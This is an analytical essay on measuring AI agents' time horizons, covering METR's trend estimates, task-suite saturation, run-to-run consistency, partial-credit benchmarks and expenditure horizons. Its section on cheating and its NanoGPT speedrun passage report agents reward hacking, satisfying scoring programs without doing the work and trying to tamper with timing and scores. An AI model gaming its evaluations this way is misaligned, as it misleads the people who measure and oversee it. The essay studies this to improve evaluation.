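Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend line. A horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, is about five doublings above the January figure for Opus 4.5. If horizons double every 196 days from that model's release in November 2025, they would reach one month in mid-2028, or in early 2027 if they double every 89 days. Halving the starting horizon would delay either date by only one doubling time. This is why Kwa and colleagues care more about the slope than about any model's exact horizon.

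Growth in time horizons probably accelerated. In the 2025 paper, o3 was already further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). The size of the acceleration is much less clear, because the fastest rate in the table comes from the shortest period, and most of the long tasks that determine the latest horizons have only estimated lengths.

### Do a few tasks decide the result?

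In 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks in the original suite were that long. The December 2025 essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that 14 tasks are too few to support the conclusions people drew from them about timelines, investment or rivalry between companies. The tasks' topics were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

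The essay's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours but none on tasks of two to four hours, a range with only six tasks. The fitted curve had to pass between these results and gave a horizon of 59 minutes, which is below the one-to-two-hour range where the model passed most of its runs. Most of the six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training for them because the skill is dangerous. There is no direct evidence of this, but if it is true, the horizon partly reflects a safety policy.

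The curve also uses the rest of the suite, so the estimate doesn't depend on 14 tasks alone, but this requires assuming a shape for the curve. One reader who replied to the essay had recalculated the horizons without that assumption, using tasks close to the 50% point, and found a similar overall trend with wider intervals.

METR's March analysis is a more direct test. It excludes the 34 of 228 tasks whose solutions or descriptions are public. Most models' 50% horizons change by 5 to 10% as a result, but that of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from the RE-Bench research problems. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and on three others the pass rate rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in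 simple checks. METR attributes the difference to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimization problems like these.

A handful of tasks can move a leading model's horizon by almost five hours without any cheating. That is about three-quarters of a doubling. Horizons have doubled about 14 times since GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, so this sensitivity casts much more doubt on rankings of the newest models than on the long-run trend.

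### Does success fall smoothly with length?

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cast doubt on the smooth curve itself, as does Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. In the 2025 data, task length accounted for 83% of the variation in average success rates. When another reader of the essay repeated the calculation without the SWAA questions, which take only seconds, the figure fell to 51%, but the slope hardly changed.

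A member of METR's team replied that this fall was to be expected, because length explains less of the variation when the range of lengths is narrower. That is statistically correct, but even among tasks longer than a minute, which are the ones that test current models, about half of the variation has other causes.

Other data show the same unevenness. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave 396 tasks to ten open models, which anyone can download.

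| Estimated human time | Average success on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 51% |
| More than 2 hours | 52% |

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gave partial credit, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document processing fell from 0.74 to 0.71. Software tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed 15 to 25 actions from an agent, but some document tasks of the same length needed only four to eight. A person spends much of that time reading, which a model does almost instantly. A single curve for a mixed suite therefore averages over kinds of work whose scores fall by very different amounts as tasks get longer.

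This makes a horizon a poor guide to success on any particular task, but it hardly affects the trend. A METR employee who replied to the essay replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed the growth to the suite's task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores rising at a roughly steady rate. With task lengths spread this way, equal gains in score produce equal numbers of doublings in the horizon.

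The essay reproduced the trend from overall scores alone, with β fixed at 0.7. According to one commenter, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%, while their horizons on the original suite were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. A nine-point gain in score from o3 to Opus 4.5 thus corresponds to a threefold gain in horizon. Progress would look much slower from the pass rates alone, so "threefold" is a fair description only if human time is a good scale of difficulty.

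### Half the tasks, or half the time

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent always solves half of them and never solves the rest, or that it has an even chance of solving each one. METR's curve would be the same in both cases because it depends only on the share of runs that passed.

Actual results fall between these two cases. According to METR, GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, passed every run on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How much results vary between runs of the same task matters to anyone who can run an agent more than once. The table assumes three runs per task and, for the middle row, an even chance of passing on the tasks with mixed results.

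| Pattern behind a 50% success rate | At least one of three runs passes | All three runs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks always solved, half never | 50% | 50% |
| A third always, a third never, a third by even chance | 63% | 38% |
| An even chance on every task | 88% | 13% |

If success is largely a matter of luck, trying again helps a lot when the user can easily check the results. A user who can't check them would prefer an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks, because a few trials would show which kinds of task to give it.

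Older results also fit a mixture. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If every task had offered the same 61% chance, the second figure would have been about 2%. The model must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### Consistency across repeated runs

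Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures this property directly. It covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, one of customer-service conversations and one of questions that require research and several steps of reasoning. If an agent passes a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

The result is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half pass and half fail. If four out of five runs pass, it is 0.36. The research group's original formula overestimated the spread between runs, so any task with mixed results scored 0. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the group corrected it in the final version of its paper.

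The agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Two agents with overall success rates of about 50% scored 0.55 and 0.67. With an even chance of success on every task, they would have scored close to zero, or slightly higher by luck with few runs. So even these agents were closer to solving the same half of the tasks every time than to having an even chance on each. Consistent failure also produces a high score. The weakest agent scored 0.80 although it succeeded only 17% of the time.

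Across models released over 24 months, the Princeton group found steady gains in success rates but only small gains in reliability, a broader measure that also covers safety, robustness to changed instructions, and how well an agent predicts its own failures. On the research questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group attributes this to larger models having more ways to approach a task. The tracker does not vary task length, so these results don't show how consistency changes with it.

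Khanal and colleagues ran tasks of different lengths, three times each. For their four strongest models, they report that outcomes varied about 2.5 times as much on tasks longer than half an hour as on shorter ones. Most of that increase follows from lower success rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it grows as a high success rate falls toward 50%. One of the four models, MiniMax M2.5, passed 93.9% of runs on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones. Those two rates alone imply a ratio of 2.4, and the reported ratio was 2.6. The measure also compares different tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent would get the same result if it repeated a long task. METR's six to eight runs per task are better suited to that question, although Khanal and colleagues mistakenly list METR as making only one.

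## What happens when models reach the longest tasks

METR estimates a model's 50% horizon by finding the task length at which the model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. This works only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. The longest tasks in the January 2026 suite take people about 30 hours. During 2026, the leading models began to pass many of the hardest tasks, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on those models' horizons.

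### Why the upper limit disappears

A pass on a long task is evidence that the horizon is at least about that long, and a failure is evidence that it isn't much longer. When failures become scarce, the lower limit stays firm but the upper one depends on very few results. METR's curve shows how quickly the estimate then grows. Solved for the horizon h, it gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the success rate on tasks of length t. The corrected horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%) imply a β of about 0.6. At that steepness, different success rates on 16-hour tasks would imply these horizons:

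| Success on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 31 hours |
| 70% | 66 hours |
| 80% | 161 hours |
| 90% | 623 hours |

Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. An agent that makes six runs on each has 30 runs, so if it starts always passing one task that it used to fail, its success rate on them rises by 20 percentage points. A rise from 60% to 80% would make the implied horizon five times as long. The real fit also uses the shorter tasks, which dampens the effect, but METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could still have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

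After the March correction, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, but the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and more than double the length of the longest task. The interval is lopsided because METR calculates it by redrawing the suite of tasks at random, and some of the redrawn suites contain few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 fails. For those suites, the fitted curve reaches 50% beyond the length of the longest task, where there are no results to check it against.

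Opus 4.6 had few clear failures on the longest tasks. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

Adding long tasks restores the upper limit for a while. On the original suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.2 times its estimated horizon. With the enlarged suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the ratio fell to 2.3. When METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 about three weeks later, the new suite was already too easy to set a tight upper limit for that model.

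### "At least 16 hours"

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers the suite's measurements unreliable above that length. The true horizon could be 20 hours or 200, so the result can't show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

Earlier evidence doesn't settle this either. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It did not adopt a curve that levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Small changes in the data would then greatly change the predicted ceiling. The models in this analysis still failed many tasks. The record for 2026 also has gaps, since METR doesn't have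 the capacity to test every notable release. By August it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Some commentators took the Mythos result to mean that nobody could measure the limits of AI any more. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos had exhausted the suite only when the required success rate was 50%. If a model has to succeed 80% or 95% of the time, many of the tasks are still too hard. He added that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years, so even tasks of a day or two cover only part of their work.

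Marcus is right that an 80% horizon is easier to bracket. For Opus 4.6 it was 1 hour 10 minutes, and the suite has many tasks shorter and longer than that. But METR calculates both horizons from the same curve, so a shortage of hard tasks distorts the 80% figure too. The two figures also serve different purposes. Someone delegating routine work needs to know how dependable an agent is, while someone worried about a dangerous ability may care whether the agent can succeed at all, even if it takes several attempts.

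Cotra thinks the measured horizons understated what agents could do. She points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), or moved a very large game to a new platform, all projects that would take people weeks or months. She no longer finds it plausible that agents will still fail half of 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026.

Her examples show that agents can sometimes finish far longer projects than their horizons suggest. But the examples are selected successes on unusually well-specified software, and they don't provide a success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October agents succeeded at only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in the company's own research work. Her forecast is therefore more plausible for tidy programming tasks than for work in general.

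### When agents cheat

An agent sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the work the task was meant to test, which researchers call reward hacking. To find such runs, METR searches the records for keywords and has both language models and people examine them. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget, the amount of text it may read and write, because an agent that runs out may fail a task it could have solved.

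The treatment of cheating matters most near the end of the suite, where few runs determine the horizon. Suppose an agent makes 30 runs on 16-hour tasks. It passes 12 honestly, fails 12 and cheats in the remaining six. With β at 0.6 again, an evaluator could arrive at any of these results:

| Treatment of the six runs | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 12 of 30 (40%) | 8 hours |
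| Leave them out | 12 of 24 (50%) | 16 hours |
| Count them as passes | 18 of 30 (60%) | 31 hours |

The horizon varies almost fourfold even though everyone agrees about what the agent did. Counting the cheating runs as failures can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have solved those tasks as often as the others, but agents may cheat more when they are stuck. Counting the runs as passes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

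METR had this problem on a much larger scale with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. The lowest is slightly below the horizon of Opus 4.6, a model from February, and the highest is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. The gap between them is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

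Converting success rates to hours exaggerates the disagreement. If Sol's curve were as steep as Opus 4.6's, the three horizons would correspond to success on about 45%, 71% and 84% of 16-hour tasks. That is still a serious disagreement about the model's capability, so a horizon for a model that often cheats means little unless the scoring rule is published with it.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

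METR had already concluded in its February progress report that it must build much longer tasks, because most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues presented TH2, a new version of the measurement that includes such tasks. They tested publicly available models, so their results don't cover stronger models that companies may be using internally.

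According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Secondary accounts put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), or roughly tenfold growth in a year. For models released since 2024, METR had previously found doubling times of 109 days on its original suite and 89 days on the January suite. If the new figure covers a similar period, it supports continued rapid growth but not a further acceleration.

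Longer tasks help only if evaluators know roughly how long they take. METR's lengths for the new tasks are estimates, and its earlier analysis assumed that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Under that assumption, a task estimated at 100 hours could easily take 25 or 400. The difference between 25 and 400 hours is four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

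Using many tasks reduces this uncertainty. If the errors were independent, the average error across 20 tasks would usually be no more than a factor of about 1.4. But averaging doesn't help if experts misjudge long projects in the same direction. If they typically expect a project to take half as long as it does, every horizon in that range is half as long as it should be. METR's factor of four comes from a suite whose longest tasks take about 30 hours, and estimates for projects lasting weeks could well be worse.

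Longer tasks may not always be harder for a model. In October, Nguyen and Fithian recommended that evaluators publish diagnostic plots with their horizons, particularly when they extend a suite to longer tasks. These plots can compare each task's human time with its difficulty for AI models. A flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes could also occur among much longer tasks, for instance between 30 and 100 hours, and would make growth in the horizon there look more impressive than it was. Nguyen and Fithian's method of estimating horizons allows for such stretches, and in their tests it predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's method did. METR's November report includes an appendix on diagnostics.

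### How robust the growth rate is

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known when it fits its curve. Nine days after METR's report, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which tests how errors in those times affect the horizons. It carries the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, including for tasks that no person had completed. AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public.

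| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons become 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any variation tested | The doubling time changes by less than 10% |

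An error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put the horizon of Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Such an error would hardly change the doubling time because it affects all horizons alike.

METR's own adjustment for errors in human times lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, but it didn't include the effect of failed attempts. If both effects applied in full, multiplying them would put the horizon between 23% lower and 10% higher, or at about 9 to 13 hours. This is only a rough guide because the two analyses use different methods, but it suggests that METR's choices largely offset one another for this model.

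Stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the necessary data. A project that would take a typical engineer 60 hours might then appear in the suite as a 30-hour task, while the lengths of short tasks would be about right. METR would therefore underestimate the newest models' horizons and how fast horizons are growing. The bias could be larger for very long tasks, since few people other than specialists can complete them. If experts overestimate how long such projects take, that would have the opposite effect, so the direction of the total error is uncertain.

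### A second index

Kinniment and colleagues also report an index called MCI and describe its statistical model in an appendix. The best-known index of this general kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score and doesn't express ability in hours.

Marcus argues that Mythos was a less dramatic advance than METR's chart suggested, because the model was not far off the existing trend on the ECI. The two measures conflict less than his argument implies. A steady rise in overall score produces repeated doublings of the time horizon on METR's suite, so a model can make an ordinary gain on an index and still add many hours to its horizon.

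An index avoids having to time people on tasks that take weeks, but it doesn't remove the need for harder tasks. If a model passes nearly everything, the results are compatible with almost any higher level of ability, whether it is measured in hours or index points. An index score also has no everyday meaning, unlike a day's work. For that reason, an index is most useful as a check on the trend in time horizons, particularly where the human times are guesses.

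### Tasks that require judgement

Horizons of several days would still be weak evidence of how well models do work that a program can't score. Newsroom America describes the central question as how far progress on tasks that can be checked automatically carries over to work such as choosing a new research direction. METR therefore included in its November report tasks that resemble the parts of AI research that are harder to check.

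In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers are well placed to judge because designing evaluations is their job. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is hard to reconcile with METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". METR rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

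Both findings can be true if the bar is a minimum standard and a useful design has to meet a higher one. For instance, a proposal might be coherent and workable without measuring anything METR wants to know. If the bar is usefulness itself, the findings contradict each other. Newsroom America takes both from MIT Technology Review and doesn't define the bar. Either way, the designs improved within a year, but even the better models were at best near the borderline.

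Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used similar material in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. One of its five tasks was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments that tests conceptual reasoning. METR wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and received no payment. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

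No program can work out how good a philosophical argument is, so evaluators have to compare a model's ratings with people's. A low score may mean that the model reasons badly, or that it weighs considerations differently from these particular raters. The task is still valuable because it tests judgement without being long. A person can presumably rate a short argument in minutes, so a model could fail at the task despite having a time horizon of many hours on software tasks.

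These results make it risky to apply METR's doubling time to research as a whole. But a gap between coding and judgement at one point in time doesn't show that judgement is improving more slowly, and the change in the evaluation-design ratings suggests that it is improving too. Nobody knows how large the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is, or how far the next one would be, so the change can't be converted into a growth rate.

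Matt Putz, one of the METR report's contributors, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been appointed to a professorship at Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said researchers would need to do much more work to fully understand these abilities.

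## Partial credit and comparisons at equal budgets

When a task is graded only as pass or fail, an agent that works for an hour and gets almost everything right receives the same zero as one that crashed in the first minute. Long tasks are expensive to run, and this grading discards most of the information from each run. Some evaluators therefore record how far the agent got, or how its score grew as it used more of its budget.

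### Counting checkpoints in office work

OSWorld 2.0 (Yuan et al., 2026) tests whether agents can do everyday and professional work on a desktop computer. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF guide, match emailed receipts against bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report, and react to a message that arrives halfway through. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

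When the agent stops, a program checks the state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, on average 27 per task. AI models judge the few things a program can't, such as whether an email suits the situation, and their judgements make up 11.5% of the total score. Full completion is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint, and partial credit is its average percentage score across all tasks. A finished task earns 100%, so the average credit on unfinished tasks, as a fraction, is (partial − full) / (100 − full).

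| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Credit on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $26 |

GPT-5.5 narrowly beats Opus 4.7 on partial credit but finishes clearly fewer tasks. On the tasks they leave unfinished, GPT-5.5 gets about as far as Opus 4.8, so most of Opus 4.8's lead comes from finishing more tasks. Among the websites that track the benchmark, Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev ranks models by partial credit because that score separates them better.

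For someone delegating work, full completion is usually a better guide than partial credit. An expense claim with one wrong amount still needs correcting, and the user may have to check all of it to find the mistake. Partial credit is more useful for spotting progress early, but it depends on what the test's designers chose to count. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but an agent can earn credit for a driving route if the scoring program checks only the stops along the way.

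The scores in the table date from June 2026, and newer models have passed them. In late November, Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, ranked Claude Opus 5 first on its *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial credit. It also listed another Opus 5 run at the same effort setting, with 31.4% and 68.3%, and didn't explain the difference. Steel.dev warns that the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading, which could be the reason. AI companies' own figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic reported 41.7% and 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 on modified tasks, and OpenAI reported 72.6% partial credit for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of the tasks. The best full-completion score has therefore risen by at least half since June and may have doubled, but these figures aren't comparable enough to rank the newest models.

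The harness also strongly affects scores on this benchmark. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among a manager that keeps a record of verified progress, an executor that does one subtask at a time, and an auditor that inspects the result. With this harness and access to command-line tools, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 8.3% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% in the official results.

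### Near misses and the choice of pass mark

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives partial credit for technical work that agents do entirely by typing commands. In many of its 46 tasks, the agent gets a deliberately broken project, such as a program that detects floods in satellite images, and has to repair it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each task into subtasks and give each subtask a score r between 0 and 1. The task's score R is their weighted average:

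R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The weights w are equal by default, though the final goal can count for more. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, so an agent gains little by making only the visible examples work.

The researchers ran 17 models once on each task, for a total of 782 runs.

| Score R | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |
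| 0.05 to 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |

With a pass mark of 0.95, the 90 runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95 count as failures, just like runs with much lower scores. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but scored in that range on five. Raising the pass mark from 0.95 to a perfect score reduces the number of tasks solved by the best model, Grok 4.5, from 13 of 46 (28.3%) to nine (19.6%). Its average score was 0.51. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved seven tasks at the 0.95 mark.

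These results are from October 2026 and include neither GPT-6 Astra nor any of Anthropic's models. The low scores are also partly due to the benchmark's design. Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and they stopped every run after 90 minutes. The average run lasted 89 minutes, so many agents must have run out of time, and some might have finished if they had had more.

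The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress in a similar way with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The number of steps agents complete can rise long before any agent finishes. According to the institute, quoted in a July note on measures of ability (METR, 2026), newer models get further because they use tokens more efficiently early on and have deeper specialist skills, which show in whether a model stalls or keeps advancing. The number of steps completed therefore depends on how many tokens an agent may use. In another test, the institute capped each run at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap agents succeeded too often for it to calculate time horizons.

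### Why the winner can depend on the budget

RE-Bench, the set of seven research problems that METR later used in its time-horizon suite, showed in 2024 how much a comparison with people depends on the budget. An agent or person starts each problem with a working but poor solution and tries to improve its score. METR rescaled the scores so that the starting solution earned 0 and METR's own reference solution earned 1. Of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, 82% scored above 0 and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

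| Total time per problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The 32 hours are a total over several separate attempts, so the comparison doesn't show what an expert could do in four uninterrupted days on one problem.

Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which let them make the easy gains while the experts were still learning the problem. The experts then kept improving their solutions, whereas extra time helped the agents much less. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but METR still considered this a good description of agents in July 2026.

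METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and more spending achieves little once an agent has found most of those. So even if $1,000 spent on an agent achieves more than $1,000 spent on a person, a second $1,000 may not, because the second run looks for the same kinds of improvement.

### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) turned this pattern into a measure it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. If G(x) is the percentage improvement an agent makes after spending x dollars, and a person needs c dollars for each 1%, the horizon h is the point where

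G(h) = h / c

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR started six models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and spent up to $10,000 per run over five days, including both the model and the computing time for its experiments.

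Training times vary slightly by chance, so an agent that keeps the best of many measurements will appear to improve even if it has changed nothing useful. When METR repeated the measurements after each run, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with horizons of $0. The other models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a gain of about 1.5% over its whole run.

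Agents can also inflate their gains by cheating or by recalling published improvements. In early versions of the test, agents tried to cheat on the timing and the final score, so METR moved both out of their reach. When METR started other runs from a record set in 2024, models used improvements that people had since published. METR found no sign that models knew of improvements made after March 2026. The project's maintainer reviewed the two best models' work and would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some of the others as brittle because they were tuned too closely to the exact target.

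The human cost is the weakest part of the calculation. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their improvements had together taken about 142 hours and saved 9.8% of the training time, or 14 to 15 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model use the published code to estimate the effort behind every improvement. The estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six known cases, and correcting for this raised them to about 16. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

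METR's figure leaves out background work and could easily be too low by a factor of two. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on the six improvements.

METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models assuming lower and higher costs for human work. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the agent's gain at that cost.

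| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

When the assumed cost rises from $1,000 to $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 27 times as large. Above $2,500, the agents' gains hardly grow, so the horizon rises roughly in proportion to the assumed cost. At $5,000 per 1%, which would allow for the background work, Opus 4.8's horizon would be around $7,000. The top figure of $14,400 exceeds what METR planned to spend on a run, so it presumably rests on the assumption that the gain stays flat.

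METR says the order of the models is roughly the same in all three cases, but GPT-5.5 is ahead at $1,000. The gains are more informative than the horizons here. Both agents found improvements worth about 1 to 1.5% and then almost stopped improving, regardless of the cost of human labour. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest since 2024 would have cost about $250,000.

The July note on measures of ability describes several alternatives, and Opus 4.8's run shows how they differ. At a fixed budget of $10,000, the agent gained about 1.5%. People would need about $3,750 for the same gain, so by that measure the agent's work cost 2.7 times as much as theirs. The agent would look better at a fixed gain of 0.5%, but it can't be compared with people at 5% because it never got there. The expenditure horizon doesn't require evaluators to choose a budget or a target, but it becomes unstable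 when the two curves rise at similar rates. It does not exist if the agent is cheaper at every budget. In that case, evaluators could still compare the two costs at a given score, or state how much the agent needs to spend for each 1% gain.

METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, and The Decoder points out that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are missing. The test also covers only agents working alone on a problem with a clear numerical target. A researcher who uses an agent for the easy gains and then takes over could do better than either working alone, but METR has not measured that combination.

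### What a long test adds to several short ones

On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models that Yuan and colleagues plotted completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Longer tasks may cause additional problems, such as an agent losing track of what it did earlier, but success would fall with length even without them because ordinary errors accumulate. An agent that completes 22% of half-hour tasks should complete five in a row only about once in 2,000 attempts, so zero successes on the longest tasks are not evidence of additional problems.

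Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate these explanations. An evaluator divides a long task into stages and tests the same agent on each stage, starting from a state in which all the earlier work is correct. Multiplying the success rates gives the rate to expect for the whole task. An agent that succeeds at each of four independent repairs 80% of the time should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its attempts. If it does, the long test has revealed nothing that the short ones did not. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about doing them in sequence makes the work harder. Peng and colleagues express the gap as a "horizon residual":

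Γ = ln(expected success / observed success) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

A residual of zero means the short tests predicted the long one exactly, and 1.41 means the agent did about four times worse than predicted. The residual can be negative if an agent doing the whole task learns from feedback or repairs its earlier mistakes.

Existing results suggest that the gap is often large in programming. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software faults arranged in 100 sequences. Agents repaired 58.9% of the faults when they started each repair from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Both figures are averages per fault, so the number of repairs in a sequence can't explain the drop. In almost half of the later failures (318 of 663), the same system had repaired the same fault when it started from correct code. On another benchmark,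 SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or higher on separate stages of software projects, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. That comparison is weaker evidence, because nobody has multiplied the separate scores to estimate the expected score for continuous work.

Long tests therefore add information, at least about whether agents can cope with the consequences of their own earlier work. Finding the cause of the residual takes further experiments, such as clearing the agent's history halfway through. The size of the residual also depends on how the evaluator divides the task. For example, telling an agent to "change the data model" reveals part of the plan, which makes the separate stages easier and the residual larger. For tasks that an agent almost never completes, the ratio is too unstable to be useful.

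### One run or the best of three

A single run of a long task is also a poor guide to what an agent can do. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 research and engineering tasks, with time limits of two to 12 hours. Its evaluation, AutoResearchEval, scores each result from 0 to 1 relative to a poor starting solution and an expert's solution. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 in the average of three runs but only 0.122 in the best of three. The weaker models could often find good solutions but did so less reliably.

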